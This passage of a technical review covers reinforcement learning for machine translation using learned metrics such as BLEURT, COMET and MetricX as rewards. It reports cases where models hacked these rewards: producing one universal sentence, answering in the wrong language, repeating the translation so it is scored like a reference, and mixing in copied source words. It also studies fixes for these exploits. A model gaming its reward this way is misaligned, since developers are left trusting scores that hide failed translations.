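Even an unrelated metric can miss a complete failure. In the run that cut English-to-Chinese BLEU by 97%, BARTScore rose by 2.4%. COMET, UniTE, BERTScore and BLEU all fell steeply, so a developer who monitored several metrics would have noticed. Yan and colleagues point out that monitoring several metrics can't reveal a flaw they all share.

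### Mixing in ordinary training, or a second metric

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German BLEURT run. One mixes the reward with ordinary training on the reference:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL

L_MRT is the expected risk, and L_NLL is the ordinary training loss. A model that writes hotel reviews assigns very low probability to the reference's words, so L_NLL heavily penalizes the exploit. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics improved, while BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before it collapsed gave larger gains on the learned metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

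The other remedy is to reward a combination of two metrics. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore kept BLEU roughly stable and improved COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, raising COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, slightly more than COMET gained when it was the only reward. This makes sense, since COMET gives the hotel review a very low score and BLEURT's high score can't offset it.

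To check that the repetition had gone, they measured the entropy of the test output, or how varied it was. If all 3,003 translations are different, the entropy is log₂ 3003, or 11.55 bits. The model trained on BLEURT alone had 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 different sentences used equally often. Both combinations reached 11.55 bits. This rules out a universal translation, but 3,003 different sentences can still contain errors, and again there were no human ratings. The section on redesigned rewards covers later work that tried combinations of BLEU and COMET on language models.

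### Ramos and colleagues' gains

In the same year, Ramos and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved translation on every kind of metric. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a pretrained text model, and then trained it by PPO with BLEU, COMET-22 or COMET-QE as the reward. COMET-QE preceded CometKiwi and doesn't use reference translations. The models translated from English into German and French, with a large WMT dataset and a small IWSLT dataset for each language pair. Ramos and colleagues filtered the noisy WMT data, keeping only the 500,000 German and 300,000 French pairs that COMET-QE scored highest. The table gives the WMT results, with the learned metrics on a scale of 100.

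| Method | German: BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | French: BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, no reward | 35.45 | 85.5 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 68.1 |
| PPO with BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 36.26 | 82.1 | 67.7 |
| PPO with COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 75.7 | 36.62 | 82.2 | 67.6 |
| PPO with COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 82.4 | 68.1 |
| MBR with COMET, no PPO | 33.58 | 88.0 | 76.5 | 34.89 | 85.0 | 69.8 |

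No scores collapsed, and BLEU rose even when COMET was the reward. But with that reward, BLEURT fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all four datasets, so the claim that all metrics improved is too strong. The same pattern recurs in training on QE metrics. The COMET gains were also modest, at 1.2 points for German and 1.7 for French on the WMT data, and 0.3 and 0.8 on the IWSLT data. According to the WMT25 estimate given earlier, raters are likely to notice a gain only when it reaches about 1.7 points.

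The choice of reward made little difference. Training on BLEU raised the German COMET score by 1.3 points, slightly more than training on COMET did. All three rewards may initially favour the same obvious corrections, or the model may simply have benefited from further training. Either way, the result is little evidence of an effect specific to COMET. For French, filtering the data mattered more than any reward. It raised BLEU from 31.49 to 35.62, and PPO with COMET then added 1.0.

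PPO does have a practical advantage over MBR decoding, because most of its extra computation happens once, during training. On one graphics processor, German training with COMET took 288 minutes. Translating the test set of 2,999 sentences took 212 minutes with MBR and 5 minutes without it. At these speeds, PPO takes less total time than MBR after about 4,200 sentences. MBR also sometimes chose an output that repeated a news headline many times. In the examples Ramos and colleagues give, combining PPO with MBR produced normal translations of these headlines.

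### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The complete collapses occurred with BLEURT and BARTScore as rewards, and Ramos and colleagues trained on neither. Training on COMET lowered BLEU in one study but not in the other, and that difference needs explaining.

| | Yan and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | small Transformer, trained from scratch | T5-Large, pretrained |
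| Parallel data | 1.3 to 4.3 million pairs | 215,000 to 500,000 pairs, WMT sets filtered |
| Algorithm | minimum risk training, 12 candidates | PPO, beam of 5 |
| COMET version | 2020, trained on MQM | COMET-22 |
| COMET reward, English to German | COMET +13%, BLEU −15% | COMET +1.4%, BLEU +1.3% |
| Human ratings | none | none |

Cleaner data probably isn't the reason, because Ramos and colleagues also ran PPO with COMET on the full, unfiltered German data, and BLEU barely changed (35.04 before, 35.05 after).

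The starting models differed in how much their BLEU scores could still improve. Yan and colleagues' German model gained nothing even when BLEU was the reward. Ramos and colleagues' models gained between 0.1 and 3.1 points with the same reward, so an improvement in general quality could hide a small loss of wording shared with the reference translations.

The strength of the optimisation seems to matter most. PPO limits how far each update can move the model, while Yan and colleagues trained until the reward peaked. The two versions of COMET use different scales, so the 13% and the 1.4% aren't directly comparable, but Ramos and colleagues also report results for MBR, which allow a comparison within one study. MBR raised German COMET by 2.5 points, twice as much as PPO, and lowered BLEU by 1.9. For French, it raised COMET by 4.5 and lowered BLEU by 0.7. Ramos and colleagues take this as a sign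 that MBR overfits to the metric and PPO generalises better. An equally good explanation is that PPO had not raised COMET enough for BLEU to fall.

### Large language models since 2025

Both studies used models and metrics that are now old, and the newer experiments on language models have less careful evaluations. In *R1-T1*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to write out its reasoning before translating, with reference-based COMET as the reward for the translation. On the languages used in training, the model scored 0.626 on COMET, compared with 0.623 for ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning had lowered the score to 0.525, so reinforcement learning mainly made up for that loss. They measured quality only with COMET, so they would have missed a fall in BLEU like the one Yan and colleagues saw.

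He and colleagues described a different exploit. Their model earned one reward for putting its answer in the required format and another based on the translation's COMET score. Their version of COMET can give negative scores, so a bad translation could lower the total. The model could then do better by breaking the format, so that its translation received no score. They removed this incentive by setting negative COMET scores to zero.

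They also reported a large COMET gain on English-to-Chinese literary text, from 0.179 to 0.322. *DeepTrans* (2025) argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a training goal and judges literature badly, which makes that gain hard to interpret.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SSR-Zero*, compared COMET with CometKiwi as rewards for the same Qwen model and found them about equally good. However, every figure in their COMET row matches the row for Gemini 1.5 Pro elsewhere in the paper, so one of the two is presumably a copying error, which makes the comparison an unreliable test of what a reference adds. They also evaluated the models only with metrics closely related to the two rewards. *A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (2025) has a more obvious version of this problem, since it uses BLEU and COMET for both training and evaluation.

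*Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating Yan and colleagues' COMET result. It reports that BLEU fell rapidly when a Qwen model was trained with COMET or CometKiwi as its only reward. None of these studies used BLEURT as a reward, so they don't show whether a language model would find BLEURT's universal translation.

Lexical rewards have side effects on language models too. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO with BLEU as the reward. The table shows the model's scores before and after training.

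| Direction | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 18.23 → 23.56 | 68.27 → 65.35 | 84.99 → 82.12 |
| English to Chinese | 31.14 → 40.11 | 63.38 → 64.57 | 69.83 → 70.21 |

BLEU rose by 5 to 9 points, while the learned metrics fell in one translation direction and barely changed in the other. The starting model had not been tuned to follow instructions, so part of the BLEU gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. Still, these results don't support treating either BLEU or COMET as a neutral measure of models trained on the other.

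### How much protection a reference gives

A reference protects a reward from being exploited only as far as the metric's score depends on that reference. BLEU's score depends on it completely, since no single sentence can share its wording with every reference. BLEURT gave the hotel review between 0.83 and 0.90 against three unrelated references, so it was effectively scoring that output without a reference.

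COMET and UniTE did much better. In six translation directions, training on them never produced a universal translation, and training on COMET lowered BLEU by between 3% and 15%. This is only partly reassuring, because the runs peaked within 800 steps and took their candidates from beam search, which favors outputs that are already likely under the model. GRPO usually samples its outputs, which produces more unusual ones, and developers apply it to much more capable models.

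References give less protection against errors that COMET barely penalises, such as a wrong year or output in Russian instead of Ukrainian. They also require parallel text, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) criticises earlier work on reinforcement learning for translation for depending on it.

A developer can easily detect a universal translation. Counting repeated outputs for different sources would have revealed both the hotel review and "Mallorca!". Scoring each output again, against a reference for a different sentence, directly tests whether the score depends on the reference. If it does, the second score should be low. This check has to run on outputs from the current model. The starting model would hardly ever have written the hotel review, so the check would probably have found nothing wrong with BLEURT.

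## What happens when a model is trained on a metric that needs no reference

A QE reward lacks even the limited protection that a reference gives. Two studies, from 2024 and 2026, tracked training on QE rewards until it failed, then tried to fix the rewards.

### Training on the best of eight

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on the best of its own samples. In each iteration, the model produced eight translations of each of 1,024 source sentences, then trained on whichever of the eight a QE metric scored highest.

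The study covered 12 settings, combining two models, two groups of languages and three rewards. The models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model for 200 languages. The high-resource group paired English with German and Chinese, and the low-resource group paired Ukrainian with English and Czech. Each model learned all four translation directions in a group at once. The rewards were COMET-QE-DA and COMET-QE-MQM, two forerunners of CometKiwi that differ in the ratings they were trained on, and UniTE-MUP, a version of UniTE that also works without a reference. The main measure of quality was BLEURT, which has serious flaws as a reward but was not used as one in this study.

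One of the study's examples shows how a QE reward can go wrong. The Chinese source is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The last column presents the three outputs as a GRPO group, although the study did not use GRPO.

| English translation requested, output produced | COMET-QE-DA reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation of the heading | 2.84 | −1.32 |
| The heading followed by five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone" | 5.60 | +1.11 |
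| A German translation of the heading | 4.58 | +0.21 |

RAFT would train the model on the output with the invented rules. GRPO would do no better, because it would give both bad outputs a positive advantage (the rewards have a mean of 4.34 and a standard deviation of 1.14) and make only the correct translation less likely.

### How a rare error spreads

Such outputs may be very rare at first. Suppose a model makes a certain error with probability p, and the metric always scores that error above a correct translation. The best of eight samples then contains the error whenever at least one of the eight does, which happens with probability

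1 − (1 − p)⁸

If fine-tuning made the model reproduce the selected outputs at exactly this rate, the result would be the new p for the next iteration. An error that begins in one output in a thousand would spread like this:

| Iteration | Share of outputs with the error |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 40.1% |
| 4 | 98.3% |

Real training is slower, because each iteration moves the model only part of the way and the erroneous translation doesn't always score highest. But the error rates that He and colleagues tracked followed a similar pattern. Outputs of abnormal length or in the wrong language stayed rare through the early and middle iterations, then surged. Someone sampling translations halfway through the run would have found little wrong with them.

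With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT fell while the reward kept rising in three of the four settings. In two of these, BLEURT rose at first, so a developer could have stopped in time. In the worst setting it fell from the start. The test results for NLLB on the low-resource languages show how bad the damage was:

| Direction | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
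| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

Three of the four directions collapsed, and He and colleagues found many outputs in the wrong language. Yet the average COMET score rose by 2.4 points, mostly because of Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET gained 16.5 points while chrF fell by more than half. COMET-22 does use a reference, but earlier tests with planted wrong-language outputs had shown that it penalises a good translation into another language only slightly. It is also closely related to COMET-QE, so a developer who trained on one and checked with the other would have judged this run a success.

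### A penalty for length and language

He and colleagues left the metric alone and added two checks around it:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P if |y|/|x| is outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language
r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise

Here |y|/|x| is the output's length in tokens divided by the source's. A language detector checks whether the output is in the requested language. The penalty P is infinite, so an output that fails cannot be selected. In the whisky example, the correct translation would then be selected as the only candidate left.

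For each language pair, the length check's bounds, L and U, enclose the most common half of the length ratios in the parallel training data. About half of those translations would therefore fail the check, and so would many correct outputs. RAFT can still work with this check because it needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight.

The table gives average BLEURT scores for all 12 settings. Each cell after the first score column shows the result without the penalty, then with it.

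| Model and languages | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

Without the penalty, BLEURT ended above its starting value in eight settings and below it in four. With the penalty, it ended higher in 11 of the 12. The exception was NLLB on the high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP, where BLEURT fell slightly with or without the penalty. He and colleagues suspect that this reward favoured errors unrelated to length or language. The penalty made the most difference for NLLB on the low-resource languages, where it turned a loss of 18 points into a gain of 6.5. It made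 much less difference elsewhere.

Some of the largest gains may have come from repairing an unusually poor starting model. Before the reward training, NLLB's chrF from Chinese to English was only 15.2, which suggests that many of its outputs were not proper English translations. Training on COMET-QE-MQM with the penalty raised the score to 43.2. From English to German, chrF started at 60.4 and ended at 60.6.

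The method needs very little data. For LLaMA-2 on the low-resource languages, training on about 10,000 source sentences worked better than continued training on up to 3 million extra sentence pairs collected automatically from Wikipedia. The method also depends on what the model has already learned. Larger NLLB models gained more, and a model trained only on translation data, without pretraining, did not benefit. This fits the contrast between Yan and colleagues' small models, whose BLEU scores fell under a COMET reward, and the pretrained models that Ramos and colleagues used.

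He and colleagues also tried minimum risk training. Without a penalty, the reward again rose while quality fell. When they added a penalty of 1, they could not get training to converge stably. Their success with RAFT therefore doesn't show that the same two checks would be enough for a method that uses the size of every reward.

Professional translators then compared LLaMA-2's translations from before and after the penalised training, choosing the better of two or calling them equal. The trained model was better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and in 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures combine wins with ties, so they don't show how often the trained model was better, but they are good evidence that the training did no general harm for this language pair. They provide little evidence about the penalty's effect, because the translators did not compare models trained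 with and without it, and LLaMA-2 had not collapsed on these languages.

### From 8% to 92% in the wrong language

*Mending the Holes*, from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, studied QE rewards with GRPO and far more languages. The team trained on news sentences with no translations, 250 for each of 1,016 translation directions, and left out directions in which the model was already good or almost useless. The model sampled eight outputs for each sentence, and MetricX-24 scored them using only the source. The team flipped the sign of the scores, so rewards ran from −25 to 0, with 0 the best.

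The main experiments used LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open language model for translation between more than 100 languages. Training it on MetricX-24 alone raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. The average output length fell from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits every language into word pieces in the same way. In translation from seven representative languages, the model's spBLEU score fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

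The paper's examples show how little MetricX-24 penalises some of these outputs. On its scale, the penalty should be about 1 point for a minor error and about 5 for a major one.

| Translation requested | Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|---|
| French to German | Italian translation | −0.35 |
| French to German | French paraphrase of the source | −0.37 |
| English to Chinese | English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 |
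| English to Chinese | Japanese translation | −3.59 |
| English to Spanish | Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| English to Spanish | Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |

A German reader can't use an Italian translation, but the metric deducted less for it than the penalty for one minor error. The examples don't include scores for correct translations of the same sentences, so they don't show by themselves that the bad outputs would have scored higher than correct ones. The change in the model's behaviour is stronger evidence, since GRPO reinforces only outputs that score well relative to the rest of their group.

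Whether a QE reward encourages copying evidently depends on the metric. In Kocmi and colleagues' copying test, CometKiwi-XL gave an untranslated source less than half the score of a reference. MetricX-24, however, gave an English paraphrase of an English source a nearly perfect score. *Mending the Holes* reports that MetricX-24 can score an exact copy just as high and that training on QE rewards led models to repeat the source in some translation directions.

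The catalogue of failures also includes translations that add content and translations that omit it. Only one of the failures was entirely new.

### Outputs that supply their own reference

The team's preliminary experiments used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, again with the QE score as the only reward. The model learned to write a translation, add a label such as "Chinese translation:", and then repeat the translation. By the end it did this in 100% of cases.

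The team traces the trick to the design of hybrid metrics, which receive the output and any reference as parts of a single text. In QE mode the metric should receive only

source, translation

but when the output contains two copies, the text becomes

source, translation, translation

which looks like the input for reference-based scoring. A reference identical to the output normally indicates an excellent translation, so the score should rise. The small model needed only to produce a repetition by chance, after which GRPO made repetitions more common.

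The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by training the same model on a metric that never accepts references. Their printed example is also less striking than the explanation suggests. An output with two copies of a Chinese translation scored −2.91 on MetricX, while a Korean translation of the same sentence scored −2.36. The trick did not appear with Qwen3-8B or LLaMAX3-8B, possibly because those models produce repetitions too rarely for training to reinforce them.

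This exploit is easy to block once someone has seen it, for instance by rejecting outputs that contain the same passage twice. A test with planted errors would probably have missed it, because no human translator makes this mistake.

### Adding word alignment

The repaired reward, which the team calls WALAR, combines MetricX-24 with two other components:

r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language
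r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y′) otherwise

GlotLID, a classifier that covers more than 1,600 languages, checks the output's language. The F1 score measures how completely the words of the source and the output match. An embedding model, BGE-M3, gives each word a vector that depends on its context, and two words count as aligned if each is a sufficiently close match for the other. Precision (P) is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of words in the output, so additions lower it. Recall (R) is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of words in the source, so omissions lower it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

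Matching the words by hand in the train example shows how this works. "Der Zug fährt heute nicht" has five words. "The train is not running today" has six, and five of them have a partner, so precision is 5/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.91. "The train is running today" has five words and four pairs, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Multiplied by 20, the difference in F1 is about 2.2 points. The reward would deduct about as much for the missing "not" as for two minor errors, in addition to whatever MetricX deducts. This helps, but a reversed meaning deserves a much larger deduction.

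Word alignment introduced a new loophole. A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so the models could raise their reward during training by mixing untranslated words into the output. GlotLID often missed these mixtures because it assigns one language to the whole text. The team therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and removes them before the alignment. In the formula, y′ is the output after this removal.

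With GRPO the penalty has to be finite, because GRPO uses the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group. RAFT can use an infinite penalty because it only picks the highest-scoring output. Even a finite penalty can shrink the effect of quality differences among the other outputs. Suppose seven outputs score close to 15 and one, in the wrong language, scores −25. The standard deviation is then about 13, so a one-point difference in quality between two of the good outputs makes their advantages differ by less than 0.08. In such a group the model learns to use the right language and hardly anything else.

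With the full reward, 4.44% of LLaMAX's outputs were in the wrong language, and the average length was 65 tokens, close to the references' 62.

### Two metrics, two winners

The team trained LLaMAX with and without word alignment to see what each component contributed. The table gives average scores for translation from the seven representative languages. The xCOMET scores use references, and outputs that GlotLID identifies as being in the wrong language get the minimum score.

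| Training reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The model trained with the reward that leaves out word alignment scored best on xCOMET, but its spBLEU score fell below its level before training. The full reward was clearly the best on spBLEU. The results split the same way for translation into the seven languages. These figures contradict the team's conclusion that the full reward performed best on both metrics.

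The weight on word alignment raises the same problem. The next table gives overall averages on the validation set for different weights. MetricX scores are negative, and closer to 0 is better.

| Weight on F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

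The best MetricX score comes with a word-alignment weight of 0, the best xCOMET score with 5 and the best spBLEU score with 20. The team chose 20, arguing that spBLEU is more dependable for low-resource languages and that training on one neural metric may inflate the others. This is reasonable, since MetricX was the reward and xCOMET is similar to it. But spBLEU, like other lexical metrics, scores a translation by its overlap with a reference, and rewarding word alignment may favour literal translations, which tend to overlap more.

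Output length gives some independent support for word alignment. Without it, the trained model's outputs averaged 79 tokens, 27% more than the references. The team blames this over-translation for the low spBLEU, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original model's outputs were even longer, at 83 tokens, and still scored higher. A few extremely long outputs could have raised the original model's average, so its typical translation might have been shorter than 83 tokens.

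How good the final model appears also depends on the metric. Across all 1,414 directions tested, the WALAR-trained LLaMAX scored 71.34 on xCOMET and NLLB-200-1.3B scored 71.24, practically a tie. On spBLEU, NLLB was almost five points ahead (24.32 against 19.49), and it was also slightly ahead on MetricX.

Gemini 3 Flash, used as a further judge, gave LLaMAX an average score of 57.25 out of 100 before training and 67.03 after. Native speakers then compared the model's translations from before and after training for two difficult language pairs, shown in random order.

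| Direction | Trained model better | Equal | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These results confirm a real improvement, and a large one for Kannada. They are more informative than He and colleagues' combined figures because they separate wins from ties. But for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the original translation was better in almost a quarter of cases. The judges did not see output from the model trained without word alignment, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with xCOMET or with spBLEU.

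### Later training runs

The language check has since become part of larger systems. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's translation models for 46 languages with GRPO. Their reward is the average of xCOMET and CometKiwi, or 0 if a language classifier rejects the output. To avoid training on noise, they kept only source sentences for which the rewards of the initial model's outputs had a standard deviation of at least 0.05. This left about 31,000 of the 264,000 sentences.

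spBLEU fell while the learned metrics rose, though the training did not collapse. Han and colleagues partly reversed the fall by averaging the weights of the models before and after reinforcement learning. This recovered 3.6 spBLEU points and lowered reference-based xCOMET by only about half a point. The averaged models were still 1.2 spBLEU points below the originals, so the reinforcement learning itself must have lowered spBLEU by about 4.8 points.

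Han and colleagues consider the remaining spBLEU loss less informative than the gains on learned metrics, because spBLEU can penalise valid rewording. It can, but their other evidence comes almost entirely from the metrics they trained on. Their largest model outscored Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on xCOMET and CometKiwi, both used without references, but scored below Gemini 3 Pro on spBLEU. Without human ratings, one can't tell how much of the 4.8-point spBLEU loss came from harmless rewording.

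A check on language and length doesn't cover every way training can collapse. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used GRPO to train two sizes of NLLB to translate from English into 13 languages. Their reward averaged CometKiwi with LaBSE, which measures how similar sentences in different languages are in meaning. They didn't check language or length. In runs of about 3,000 steps, chrF++ rose for every language. In a 10,000-step run, the Tibetan model improved at first, but then its chrF++ fell below 2.

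Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the Tibetan collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Late in training, the outputs for each sentence received almost identical rewards, and the division turned tiny differences into updates large enough to make the model's output useless. They had added 0.0001 to the standard deviation as a safeguard, but differences of 0.001 are still ten times larger. They recommend monitoring quality on separate data and keeping the best checkpoint, which works only if the quality measure is sound.

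They also suspect reward hacking in Yoruba, where the larger model gained 0.12 on chrF++ and lost 0.006 on COMET-22, but both changes are too small to support that. Their human comparison is more useful. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations per language. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original in 8%, though part of this gain may come from using the correct script, since the original model often confused Traditional with Simplified Chinese. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, annotators had no significant preference, although chrF++ had risen by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

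### Hallucinations that pass every check

He et al. acknowledge that their penalty doesn't detect hallucinations. A fluent sentence with the wrong content avoids the penalty if it has a normal length and is in the right language, so its reward depends entirely on the QE metric.

Word alignment is a better check, because an output unrelated to the source should have few matching words, but it is weaker against substitutions. If a translation says "bus" instead of "train", or 1980 instead of 1970, the wrong word may still align with the original one, because both occupy the same place in the sentence and have similar vectors. The WALAR threshold for a match is only 0.001, so even a weak match counts. Amrhein and Sennrich suspected that COMET tolerated wrong years because different numbers had similar vectors, and BGE-M3 may have the same weakness. The alignment also ignores how words relate,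 so "the dog bit the man" could align perfectly with a source in which the man bit the dog.

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) used BLASER 2.0-QE to detect hallucinations. This metric estimates how similar the source and the translation are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The translations it flagged became the rejected examples in preference training. Neither He and colleagues nor the Carnegie Mellon team included such a detector. Adding one to a GRPO reward would probably catch more hallucinations at first, but BLASER is itself a learned QE metric, so the model could learn to exploit its errors too.

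### When the language check is wrong

Both repairs also depend on language identification software, whose accuracy varies greatly. He and colleagues warn that it is unreliable for languages with very little data. According to *ConLID* (2025), a version of GlotLID reached an F1 score of 0.97 on the FLORES-200 test set but 0.89 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The two tests cover different numbers of languages, 199 and 360, so the type of text doesn't explain the whole gap. WALAR's evaluation used FLORES sentences, on which GlotLID is probably most accurate.

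Closely related languages are much harder to tell apart. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) tested language classifiers on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, whose speakers can mostly understand one another. The table shows the share of Serbian texts in Latin script that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test data | GlotLID | OpenLID-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary debates (1,060 sentences) | 31.6% | 53.8% |
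| Twitter users (94) | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Web texts (110) | 3.6% | 50.0% |

The web texts were an unusually hard sample because an earlier version of OpenLID had mislabelled most of them. The parliamentary sentences are the closest to what a translation model produces. Some are valid in more than one of the languages, so a classifier that must choose one will sometimes reject a correct answer.

If a developer used GlotLID to check translations into Serbian in Latin script, and it performed as it did on the debates, about two thirds of correct outputs would receive −25. GRPO would then favour wording that GlotLID labels Serbian, whether or not it improved the translation. A Serbian translation that GlotLID labels Croatian would also pass when the user had asked for Croatian.

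An evaluation that relies on the same classifier as the reward can't detect these mistakes. The Carnegie Mellon team used GlotLID in the reward, to count wrong-language outputs, and to adjust the xCOMET, MetricX and Gemini scores. The reported share of Swahili outputs in the correct language rose from 83% to almost 100%, but this only shows that GlotLID classified almost all of them as Swahili. The improvement is probably real because Swahili is not easily confused with most other languages, but a different classifier or a human check would have been better evidence.

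The classifier does not distinguish between some language varieties. Fedorova and colleagues merged eight varieties of Arabic into a single label in OpenLID-v3, the classifier that Han and colleagues used. A system that should write Egyptian Arabic but produces Modern Standard Arabic would pass that check every time. Raters at WMT25 penalised this error severely.

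## Experiments with redesigned rewards

The penalties in *Mending the Holes* and similar work each target an error that someone has already seen. Other researchers have changed the reward itself, hoping to leave the model less to exploit. They added a lexical metric, rewarded individual words, retrained the reward model as the translator improved, or had a judge compare several candidates at once. (The next section covers the rewards of released systems such as TranslateGemma and Hunyuan-MT.)

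The teams report higher scores in almost all of these experiments, but often on metrics related to the reward, and only two teams report human ratings of their trained models.

### Adding BLEU to COMET

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains, including law, medicine and fiction. They compared five rewards: BLEU, COMET-22, CometKiwi, and BLEU combined with either learned metric. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward, BLEU fell rapidly, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. The remedy they adopted is a simple sum, with both metrics on a scale from 0 to 1:

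r = BLEU + COMET

An output in the wrong format scores −2. With this reward design, BLEU and COMET rose together throughout training. A vague paraphrase shares few word sequences with the reference, so its low BLEU score now reduces its reward, even if it gains on COMET.

Equal weights don't give the metrics equal influence, because GRPO responds to differences within a group, and BLEU usually varies much more than COMET among translations of one sentence. Suppose one output scores 0.86 on COMET and 0.25 on BLEU, and another scores 0.83 and 0.40. The second has the higher sum, 1.23 to 1.11, although the first leads on COMET by more than the 0.017 difference that raters tend to notice between systems. The sum may therefore behave more like a BLEU reward than the equal weights suggest. That would be a drawback, since Feng and colleagues found that training on BLEU alone lowered scores on the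 learned metrics for Chinese to English.

*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses chrF as the only quality measure in its reward. It deals with legal texts, where fixed terminology leaves less room for legitimate paraphrase, so a lexical reward is easier to defend there than for subtitles or novels.

Ye and colleagues used the summed reward to train TwT, a translation system that writes out its reasoning before translating. They measured quality as the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. Two of these metrics make up the reward, and the third is closely related to it. Three professional translators also compared the larger version, TwT-14B, with other systems on 100 Chinese–English examples.

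| System | Quality, training domains | Quality, other domains | Translators preferred TwT-14B | Preferred this system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwT-14B | 66.62 | 66.46 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.23 | 67.29 | 27.5% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.40 | 65.62 | 41% | 47% |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 64.29 | – | 54% | 30% |

TwT-14B has the best automatic score on the training domains, though its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is small enough to be chance. The translators preferred both DeepSeek models. TwT's automatic lead is probably due in part to the test sets, which come from the same collections as the training data, so TwT could learn the wording typical of their references. On other domains, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than TwT. TwT still clearly beat TowerInstruct, a model of similar size, which is a good result.

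Ye and colleagues also claim that TwT makes fewer style errors. A language model classified each system's errors, and style accounted for 26% of TwT's, compared with about 30% for the others. Accuracy errors made up 55% of TwT's total, the largest share of any system. Because these percentages are shares of each system's own errors, they don't show whether TwT made fewer errors of either kind.

The experiments didn't compare models trained with and without BLEU in the reward. The evidence for the sum is therefore that it keeps BLEU from falling, which is expected when the reward includes BLEU.

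### Rewarding individual words

A single score for a whole translation doesn't show which words were wrong. xCOMET also marks error spans, and *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses these spans as the reward. Each token gets a number based on the severity of its span, and a version of PPO adjusts each token's probability separately.

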